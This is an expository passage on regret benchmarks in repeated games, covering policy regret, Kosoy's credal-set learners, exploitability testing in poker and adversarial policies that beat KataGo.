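If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the best reply in hindsight. If its play varies widely, the benchmark falls towards the ordinary value. An opponent that alternated between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) would lower it to 0.5. The algorithm in the paper has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against a fixed opponent and $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. It adapts to cases in between without knowing in advance how often or how much the opponent will change. If the opponent switches policy $L$ times, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{LK}$. The $\sqrt K$ bound from the weighted candidate tables also holds for this benchmark, so a learner does not need more data to beat the ordinary value in this way, though it does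 need far more computation.

### Policy regret with states

Policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's reactions, is even harder to keep low. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that limiting the opponent's memory is not enough. Even an opponent that ignores the learner but switches between a few policies can cause regret that is exponential in the length of the episode. An opponent that reacts only to the learner's current policy, and always in the same way to the same policy, is no easier if its reactions follow no pattern, because the learner may have to try every policy. With five steps, four states and two actions, there are about a million policies.

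They therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its strategy in a given state and step depends only on what the learner does in that state and step. In the same small game, the learner then has only 40 reactions to learn, one for each combination of step, state and action. Their algorithm's policy regret is of order $\sqrt{H^5 S n^2 m K}$ against a consistent opponent that reacts only to the current policy.

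If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner has to keep each policy for a while to see how the opponent settles down. Their second algorithm tries policies in long blocks and discards those that look clearly worse than the best. The bound still grows as $\sqrt K$, but it also contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state and action. If $d$ is 0.01, the factor is 10. Both algorithms require the learner to see the opponent's actions, and both search through all the policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents with bounded memory in games where the learner sees only part of the state.

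An opponent that plans ahead can violate consistency, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests. In the two-step example, suppose the learner always plays row 2 at step 1 and its equilibrium strategy in G at step 2. If it would mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's best reply at step 1 is column 1, which limits the learner to 0.5 in total, while column 2 would give it 1. If it would always play rock there, the opponent's best reply at step 1 is column 2, because the learner then wins 1 and loses it again. The opponent's reply at step 1 therefore changes even though the learner's strategy at that step stays the same. Against an opponent that always gives the most damaging reply, policy regret equals Nash regret, so Q-ol keeps policy regret to order $\sqrt K$ without assuming consistency.

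## Using the value when the opponent is an uncertain environment

A guaranteed payoff can be a sensible target even when nobody is trying to beat the learner. For example, a city setting its traffic lights has no adversary, but it cannot predict drivers, events and weather well enough to assign probabilities. It can treat these factors together as the opponent in a zero-sum game and aim for the highest payoff it could guarantee against that opponent. This approach helps most when the learner has no accurate model of its environment, which is often unavoidable if the environment contains another learner.

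### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about its opponent and updates these probabilities as it plays. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied such learners playing a game repeated forever. Each knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, both eventually predict the play accurately and end up in a Nash equilibrium.

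Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard this condition is to meet. In his matching pennies example, the learner wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the value is 0. Suppose each player believes the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility some probability. If both show heads in round 1, the learner expects more heads and keeps showing heads. The opponent, who wants the coins to differ, also expects more heads and switches to tails.

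From round 2 the learner therefore shows heads and the opponent shows tails. Tails in round 2 rules out "always heads", and the learner has already ruled out "always tails", so it concludes that the opponent is tossing a fair coin. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so the learner has no reason to stop showing heads. After 1,000 rounds it has lost 998 points, all of them Nash regret, and it attributes the losses to bad luck.

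Neither player in this example uses any of the three strategies that the other considered. A longer list of strategies does not help, because the best response to it is more complicated still. Nachbar proves that this problem is general. For any predictable strategy the learner might play, there is an equally simple strategy that beats it every round. If the learner's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, it must give that opponent so little probability that it could not learn to predict the opponent if they met. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this problem arises however patient the players are.

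No method of prediction works against every opponent, because an opponent could show heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. Each forecast would then be wrong by at least one half.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids the problem in theory by using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. If all the players have access to one, a Bayesian player's hypotheses can include other Bayesian players as capable as itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same device to build a strategy class that satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Kosoy and Pathak still regard the problem as open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), because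 nobody has found a general and natural class of strategies that includes the strategy of the agent that learns with it. They add that a learner's hypotheses are likely to exclude the truth if its opponent can predict it or runs nearly the same program.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Hedge avoids the grain-of-truth problem because it has no hypotheses about the opponent. But it needs a manageable number of actions, and a city can set its lights in infinitely many ways. To learn anything about settings it has not tried, the city must assume some connection between settings and results. Kosoy proposes hypotheses that describe only part of this connection.

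The Ellsberg paradox illustrates such a hypothesis. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is the chosen color. People usually price red and black equally within each urn, but they price both bets lower for urn II. No single probability can explain this. If the probability of red in urn II is $q$, the two bets are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$. These add up to $100, as they do for urn I, so the urn II bets cannot both be worth less.

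A credal set can explain it. Suppose a person thinks only that the probability of red in urn II lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and prices each bet by its worst case. Both bets on urn II are then worth $40, while both bets on urn I are worth $50. The person can do better on urn II by tossing a coin to decide which colour to back. This wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it guarantees an expected $50. The calculation is the same as for a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the probability of red. Kosoy points out that this opponent is only a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

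*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the use of sets of probabilities to Levi and Walley. Considering only closed and convex sets loses no generality, because adding averages and limits of the distributions in a set does not change its worst case.

In Kosoy's learning problem, a hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(a)$ of distributions over outcomes to each action $a$. One hypothesis on the learner's list, $h^*$, is true, but the learner does not know which. In each round the learner chooses an action, and the imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chooses any distribution from $h^*(a)$. Nature's choice may depend on the action and on everything that has happened so far. The learner then sees an outcome $o$ drawn from that distribution and receives the payoff $r(a,o)$. The most that a hypothesis allows the learner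 to guarantee, and the learner's regret over $T$ rounds, are

$$V_h = \max_a \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\,[r(a,o)], \qquad R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

A repeated game with an unknown payoff table is a special case. The actions are the learner's mixed strategies, and each hypothesis is a possible table. Nature may choose any column after seeing the mixture but before the learner draws a row. In this case, $V_{h^*}$ is the value of the game, and $R_T$ is the Nash regret.

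### Traffic lights

In Kosoy's example, one road in a city leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another leads to a cinema, and a third crosses both. The total number of leisure trips and the traffic on the crossing road are both steady on average. But the split between beach and cinema may change in any way from day to day, and may depend on how the traffic lights are set. A hypothesis is a pair of numbers, the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road.

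Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the crossing road each day, and each set of lights repeats every 60 seconds. A driver meets a red light of $r$ seconds with probability $r/60$ and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average. The table shows the total waiting time per day under two settings.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Even split | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
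| Red for 20 seconds on the beach road, 40 on the cinema road | 117 minutes | 167 minutes | 217 minutes |
| Red for 30 seconds on both | 150 minutes | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |

The even setting keeps the total to 150 minutes however people divide their trips, and no other setting with a 60-second cycle has a better worst case. Kosoy's benchmark is therefore 150 minutes a day. Methods for slot machines with fixed odds do not apply, because the way people divide their trips can change. Methods that compare the learner with the best action in hindsight can handle infinitely many actions only if the payoff varies regularly with the action. Here it might not, since a slightly longer red light might suddenly send everyone to the cinema.

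Kosoy says that gaining this generality means accepting a weaker notion of regret. If everyone goes to the beach every day, a city that keeps the even setting has no regret under this notion, although the other setting would have cut waiting by 33 minutes a day.

### Optimism over hypotheses

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, adapts the optimistic method for payoff tables to hypotheses of this kind. It repeats four steps.

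1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis on the list with the highest guarantee, and choose the action that achieves it.
3. Play that action until the average outcome is clearly incompatible with some hypothesis on the list.
4. Remove every hypothesis that the average outcome contradicts.

Suppose the city thinks there may be only 300 leisure trips a day, when there are actually 600. With 300 trips, the best waiting time it can guarantee is 100 minutes, by setting 40 seconds of red on both leisure roads. The optimistic city tries this setting. With 600 trips, the waiting time is 167 minutes, 17 more than the true benchmark, but the trip counts soon rule out the low estimate. If the counts had stayed consistent with 300 trips, the city would have had its guaranteed 100 minutes and no reason to learn more.

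As with optimism about a payoff table, the learner falls short of the true guarantee only while collecting the evidence that rules out an optimistic hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak note that the learner may never identify the true hypothesis, because nature may never make some of the choices that hypothesis allows. This does no more harm than not knowing the payoffs in a column that the opponent never plays.

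To limit the cost of the removals, Kosoy assumes that each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. If there are $Z$ unknown parameters and $W$ equations, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{C\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}}{S}\,\sqrt{T},$$

leaving out logarithms. The number of actions does not appear. $C$ resembles the condition number of a matrix, and is large when some errors in the parameters are much harder to detect than others. $S$ measures the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. When they only graze the boundary, $S$ is close to zero, and a tiny error in the parameters can greatly change which outcomes are possible. Kosoy proves that some dependence on $Z$, $C$ and $S$ is unavoidable, but does not know whether $W$ has to appear.

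The restriction to equations excludes natural hypotheses such as "this setting earns at least 0.6", which is an inequality. Kosoy analyses a family of inequality hypotheses in which the learner's actions have $D$ dimensions, and shows that every learner's regret grows at least like $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so the regret per round shrinks very slowly, at best like $T^{-0.1}$.

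### The best guarantee among the true hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy allow any class of hypotheses that assign a convex set of distributions to each action. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements and nearby objects with ordinary probabilities, but not the behaviour of the people it meets.

Their choice of benchmark also matters for games with states, which fit this framework if each action is a whole policy for an episode. Like the value, their benchmark avoids the exponential regret of the combination-lock games. For games with $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $n$ actions, where an episode pays at most about 1 in total, they achieve regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3 n K}$. The earlier bound grows faster, as $K^{2/3}$, but has smaller factors. With ten steps, ten states and ten actions, the new bound becomes better only after about 100 million episodes,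 ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither bound requires the learner to see the opponent's actions, which Appel and Kosoy consider important because an environment may have no visible actions.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each only partly describes the world. Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least about the best payoff that any true hypothesis guarantees. In G, suppose the learner knows the payoffs and considers three hypotheses about the opponent. The opponent in fact plays column 1 with a probability that varies between 0.7 and 0.9 and averages 0.8.

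| Hypothesis | Best guarantee per round | True of this opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent may play any mixture | 0.5 | Yes |
| The opponent always plays column 1 with probability at least 0.7 | 0.6, by playing row 1 | Yes |
| The opponent always plays column 1 with probability at most 0.4 | 0.6, by playing row 2 | No |

Over 1,000 rounds, a learner whose regret is at most 30 on each hypothesis earns at least 570 if the hypothesis with the 0.7 limit is true, although the value of the game over those rounds is 500. Against the most damaging opponent, only the top hypothesis is true, and the learner earns at least 470. The same algorithm gives both guarantees without knowing in advance which kind of opponent it faces. But a hypothesis has to hold in every round, so if the opponent dropped to 0.6 for even a few rounds, the hypothesis with the 0.7 limit would be false and the guarantee would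 go back to 470.

In a table this small, Hedge does at least as well without any hypotheses. The best strategy in hindsight always earns at least as much as any true hypothesis guarantees, and Hedge comes close to that strategy, earning at least 631 here. Such hypotheses are more useful in problems like the traffic lights, where the learner cannot compete with the best action in hindsight.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates the outcomes of each action with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever the hypothesis rules them out. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible, so the odds must come to agree with every true hypothesis.

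The market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still lead the learner to choose the wrong arm. Suppose one arm pays 0.8 in every round, a true hypothesis is only that it pays at least 0.7, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis, but if another arm reliably pays 0.85, the learner will choose the first arm and earn 50 points less over 1,000 rounds than it would have with the second. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates the payoff.

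They also work out which problems a learner can solve. Given the market's estimate, the learner looks for a way of choosing actions that either earns well or reveals that the estimate is wrong. Their fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures the regret that remains under hypotheses too close to the estimate to distinguish from it. If this coefficient shrinks like some power of the distance that counts as "too close", and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, the learner's regret grows like $T$ to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

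### Learning in a reasonable time

Neither Kosoy's thesis nor Appel and Kosoy's paper shows that a computer could run its algorithm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of problems where this is possible. In these problems, the learner's actions and the outcomes each form a ball, and the payoff is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the action and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the outcome, and $S$ must not be too small.

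Their simpler algorithm plays each action for a block of $n$ rounds. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around the combinations of action and outcome it has learned to expect, and chooses the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best. If a block's average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Such a block may add up to order $n$ to the regret, but there are only about $\ln n$ of them. Every other block adds about $\sqrt n$ because of noise. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $n + T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $n$ would be about 10,000.

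Waiting for the end of a block wastes rounds when the outcomes are already plainly surprising after ten. The better algorithm measures how surprising the outcomes are after every round and ends the block once the surprise is large enough. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes.

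Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

| Change to the class | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex (the distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Actions form a simplex | Efficient, by running Exp3 on the corners |
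| Actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides) | NP-hard |
| The equations also multiply the action by the outcome and the unknown parameters | NP-hard |

In the NP-hard cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The traffic lights fall outside the efficient class because waiting time depends on trips multiplied by a function of the light settings. Simplex outcomes are also common, since they arise whenever the learner sees one of a fixed list of results. The efficient class is therefore narrow, although a problem outside it may have special structure that makes it easy.

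Kosoy and Pathak connect their work with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They describe a world in which AI systems act on behalf of groups of people and have only partial information about one another. Each system's environment then includes others at least as capable as itself, and the truth is unlikely to be among its hypotheses. They cite the suggestion that efficient learners for this situation are crucial to alignment, and call their own result a small step. Alignment motivates the research, but none of their theorems is about the goals of an AI system.

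### When the world is kinder than the hypotheses

The benchmark assumes the worst case that a hypothesis allows. When the environment is more favourable, an agent with low regret may still behave very foolishly. The blog post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines this problem for infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory that includes credal-set learning.

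This example adapts the main one in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, with invented payoffs. A learner loses 1 point each day it touches a hot stove and 2 points each day it rains. Touching the stove does not affect the weather, so the learner should never touch it. Each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of rain. Suppose a learner touches the stove every day as long as dry and rainy days strictly alternate, and stops for good once the pattern breaks.

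This learner has low regret on every hypothesis. If the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the pattern breaks so soon that the learner touches the stove fewer than three times on average. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, nature could keep the pattern going forever, and the learner would lose an average of 2 points a day. But nature could also make it rain every day, and then the learner would lose 2 points a day even if it never touched the stove. The benchmark is therefore −2 a day, and the learner's regret is about zero. If the real weather alternates for 1,000 days, the learner loses 2,000 points instead of 1,000 without any regret.

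Nash regret has the same weakness in ordinary games. In the version of G with a third column, an opponent that plays column 3 for 100 rounds gives the learner 40 points more than the value. The learner could then waste 40 points in later rounds and still have no Nash regret. External regret does count the points lost by touching the stove, since never touching it would have saved a point every day whatever the weather. But low external regret may be unattainable in the problems that credal sets are for.

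A hypothesis that the weather alternates would fix this case, but the learner could make the same mistake with some other pattern. Credal sets do, however, improve on ordinary hypotheses in one respect. Suppose it rains exactly on the days whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1), which is about 61% of days. If a learner's hypotheses are all ordinary finite models of the weather, none of them makes this sequence likely, so the learner can touch the stove throughout the sequence with almost no regret.

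With credal sets, the learner can use the simple hypothesis that it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9 and that anything may happen on other days. This hypothesis is true and allows rain on at most two thirds of days, so the learner can guarantee a loss of no more than 1.33 a day. A learner with low regret on this hypothesis cannot keep touching the stove during the square-free sequence, because that would mean a loss of 2.22 a day.

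The post shows why an obvious remedy fails, namely adding hypotheses under which everything apart from the stove causes an average loss of at most some fixed amount a day. If the average is over a fixed number of days, wet and dry spells that keep getting longer will eventually refute every such hypothesis, and the learner is again free to touch the stove. If the average is over the learner's whole life, the learner may need to spend a large part of its life testing the hypothesis, and learning in the usual sense becomes impossible.

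Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret under a prior, instead of any policy with low regret, does not remove the problem either. In the post's example, the weather spells out a message in Morse code that promises a long dry spell if the learner touches the stove until a certain day. A learner whose prior favours truthful messages may obey, find that the promise was false, and then obey the next message. The post acknowledges that such a prior is contrived and suggests that one favouring simple hypotheses might avoid this problem.

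The post concludes that the guarantees are still weak but better than those of the classical theory, which seems fair. The learner is safe against anything its hypotheses allow, but how sensibly it behaves in a more favorable environment depends on whether some simple hypothesis explains most of what makes that environment favorable.

### Haggling in games that are not zero-sum

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can earn as much as it could have guaranteed and still do badly, as in Nash's matching game. Some researchers conjecture that learners who are optimistic over partial hypotheses would do better in such games, through a process they call infra-Bayesian haggling. Each learner acts on the hypothesis under which it can guarantee itself the highest payoff, and gives up that hypothesis when the other player's moves contradict it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting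 whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each learner would first hope to exploit the other, so both would defect. As these hopes failed, each would turn to less ambitious hypotheses, including ones in which the other player cooperates in return for cooperation.

The conjecture for two players is that play settles either close to an outcome that cannot be improved for one player without harming the other, or where one player gets only what it could have guaranteed while the other plays a best response. The researchers have proved only that, in the long run, a learner of this kind earns at least what any true hypothesis on its list guarantees. The rest is an informal argument about a simplified model without random hypotheses, and it does not ensure a fair division. A learner whose starting beliefs lead it to lower its demands much faster than the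 other player does may end up with little more than its guarantee.

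## Checking how far a trained player falls short of the value

Most strong game-playing programs have no proven guarantee, so testers have to measure how far they fall short of the value. To do this, testers need to know the value, or at least limits on it, and how the program does against its worst possible opponent. They can calculate the shortfall exactly for small payoff tables and for at least one form of poker that people play for money. In Go and other larger games, they can only search for opponents that do well against the program and report the worst result they find.

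### Finding the value or limits on it

The value of a symmetric game, such as rock-paper-scissors, is 0. A tester can create this symmetry in any two-player game by making the players swap seats after every round. Nobody knows who would win a perfectly played game of Go on a full board, but if the players draw lots for black, the value to each is half a win.

For a small payoff table, the linear program gives the value exactly. For a larger game, any two strategies $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ give limits on it, however imperfect they are:

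$$\min_q \hat p^\top A q \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_p p^\top A \hat q .$$

The row player can guarantee at least what $\hat p$ guarantees, and the column player can hold the row player to what the best reply to $\hat q$ earns. Suppose two half-trained programs play G, one choosing rows with probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and the other choosing columns with probabilities (0.6, 0.4).

| Strategy | Against the first action | Against the second action | Limit on the value |
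|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (0.7, 0.3) | 0.525 | 0.475 | at least 0.475 |
| Columns (0.6, 0.4) | 0.55 | 0.4 | at most 0.55 |

The value therefore lies between 0.475 and 0.55. Against the right opponent, the row player can fall 0.025 a round short of 0.5, and the column player can concede 0.05 a round more than 0.5. Playing the programs against each other doesn't reveal these weaknesses, because the row player then averages 0.505 a round, which is very close to 0.5.

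The limits hold only if the tester finds the true best replies. A tester who tried only column 1 against (0.7, 0.3) would conclude that the value is at least 0.525, which is false.

### Exploitability is worst-case Nash regret

The exploitability of a strategy is the value minus what the strategy earns against the opponent that is worst for it:

$$E(p) = v - \min_q p^\top A q .$$

A player that uses $p$ in every round has a Nash regret of $\sum_t (v - p^\top A q_t)$. Each term is at most $E(p)$, and every term equals $E(p)$ if the opponent always plays the most damaging column. The exploitability of a fixed strategy is therefore its largest possible Nash regret per round. For (0.7, 0.3) in G, it is 0.025, or 25 points over 1,000 rounds.

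If a program keeps learning during the match, the exploitability of its current strategy limits its loss only until the strategy changes, so testers usually freeze the program first.

Papers combine the two players' shortfalls in different ways. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) adds them to get NashConv and divides that sum by twice the range of the payoffs. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two shortfalls. For the pair of programs above, the sum is 0.075, which is also the distance between the two limits on the value, and the average is 0.0375. Neither figure is enough to work out the row player's own exploitability, which is 0.025.

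### How many rounds it takes to detect a shortfall of 0.01

A tester who can't see the program's probabilities can estimate its Nash regret from the payoffs it earns in a match. Luck adds noise to the estimate. If the payoff in one round has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $T$ rounds has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt T$.

Suppose the tester flags a player whose average falls more than $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt T$ below the value. A player that truly earns the value then has a 5% chance of being flagged. To catch a player with a true shortfall of $\Delta$ 95% of the time, the shortfall has to be twice that margin, so

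$$T = \left(\frac{3.29\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, and detecting a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 27,000 rounds at that maximum. It takes about 13,500 rounds in G for a player using (2/3, 1/3), whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.354. A tester who stops after 6,800 rounds, when the margin is also 0.01, will miss this shortfall half the time. Detecting a shortfall of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many rounds.

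These figures assume that averages follow a bell-shaped distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only that each payoff lies between 0 and 1, gives about 60,000 rounds for the same two error rates. A version of it also covers opponents that adapt as they play. An error in the value itself shifts the estimate by the same amount per round however long the match lasts.

Long poker tests can be expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested language models over at least 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium, at about 30 cents a hand for GPT-5.5. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fairly low variance, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). With that much variation, detecting a shortfall of 0.01 big blinds a hand would take 2.7 million hands, which would cost about $800,000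 at 30 cents a hand.

Testers therefore try to remove luck from the results. In duplicate poker, the players replay the same cards with the seats swapped, so neither gains from being dealt better hands. *PokerSkill* used a method called AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand. If testers know the program's probabilities, they can also score each round by the expected payoff instead of the payoff from the action the program drew.

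*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested nine language models against the poker program Slumbot for only 100 hands each, too few for reliable results. Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, did best, winning 2.8 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5 won 0.1. Even with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds a hand, luck would move a 100-hand average by about 1 big blind either way, and results vary much more in the no-limit game they played.

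### Why a winning record does not show that the value is secure

A long match with little luck accurately measures a player's payoff against one opponent, but exploitability depends on the opponent that holds the player to its lowest payoff. For example, if a row player in G mixes its rows evenly, its exploitability depends on the column that gives it the lowest average payoff.

| Opponent in G | Average payoff of (1/2, 1/2) |
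|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 |
| Column 1 a quarter of the time | 0.5625 |
| Column 2 every round | 0.625 |
| Column 1 every round | 0.375 |

A tester who never tries the last opponent will conclude that the player earns at least the value. The equilibrium opponent is the least informative of the four because every row strategy in G earns 0.5 against it. Testing against a near-perfect program is therefore a poor way to find weaknesses, although it sounds like the most demanding test.

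Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report a large and careful tournament of this kind. Ten leading language models as of February 2026 played heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 duplicate hands, for a total of 900,000. The players swapped seats, so the value is 0. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and beat all nine opponents.

GPT-5.2's Nash regret in the tournament was therefore strongly negative. But its opponents had not studied how to beat it, beyond what a model could pick up in a run of 100 hands, so the result doesn't show how much a specialist could win against it. The ranking also depends on who took part. Grok 4 came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings but finished third, with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, because it won those three by large margins, especially the one against GPT-5 mini.

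### An exact worst case in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet and limit the number of raises. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for the game and calculated exactly the most that any opponent could win against it on average.

The game has about 14 trillion decision points, even after equivalent ones are merged. The method, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, puts a small no-regret learner at each decision point and has the program play against itself. As with Hedge, low regret on both sides brings the pair of strategies close to equilibrium. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers, or about 900 years on a single processor core. To find the worst case, the team used a shortcut that avoids going through every possible sequence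 of cards and bets. They checked the shortcut on small games and against independent calculations.

The strategy, later named Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The calculation also shows that the game's value to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The gap of about 2 thousandths is the sum of what Cepheus can lose in the two seats, and the exploitability is the average of those two losses.

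Bowling and colleagues stopped there because of a sample-size calculation in reverse. Suppose an opponent plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands, and luck alone could move the average by

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds.}$$

An opponent that wins less than 0.001 a hand on average has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of perfect play. "Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" calls the game "essentially weakly solved" on this basis.

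The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compares the exact exploitability of older programs with how much they lost to Cepheus over a million pairs of duplicate hands, both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability (exact) | Loss to Cepheus (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
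| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than earlier versions did. But against an opponent that exploited its mistakes as fully as possible, it would have lost 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than half of the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Its designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the whole strategy. Cepheus took little advantage of the mistakes because it plays close to equilibrium.

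Luck can also mislead a tester who picks out the best of many players. More than 39,000 usernames played Cepheus on a public website, and the highest scorers were more likely to be lucky than strong. Bowling and colleagues therefore ranked the regular players using half of each player's games and measured their results against Cepheus in the other half. In those remaining games, Cepheus beat the top fifth by 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

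### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute a Go program's worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents to find a case where KataGo does badly. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human.

Each adversary started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

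The first adversary beat KataGo when it played without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then forbade such passes and trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

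Even amateurs beat the adversary, so it does not beat KataGo by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by professionals, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions trained this way and tried two more defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

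The table below gives the adversaries' win rates. The right-hand column is the win rate minus one half, which is the program's shortfall from the value if the players take each colour equally often. The shortfall also depends on how many positions the program examines before each move, since a program that looks further ahead is in effect a different player.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability, in wins per game |
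|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | at least 0.47 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | at least 0.22 |
| With ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | no limit above 0 |
| The same, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | at least 0.41 |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | at least 0.06 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | at least 0.31 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | no limit above 0 |
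| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | at least 0.28 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is a lower bound, because a better adversary might win more. The bounds also have sampling error. The 72% comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%.

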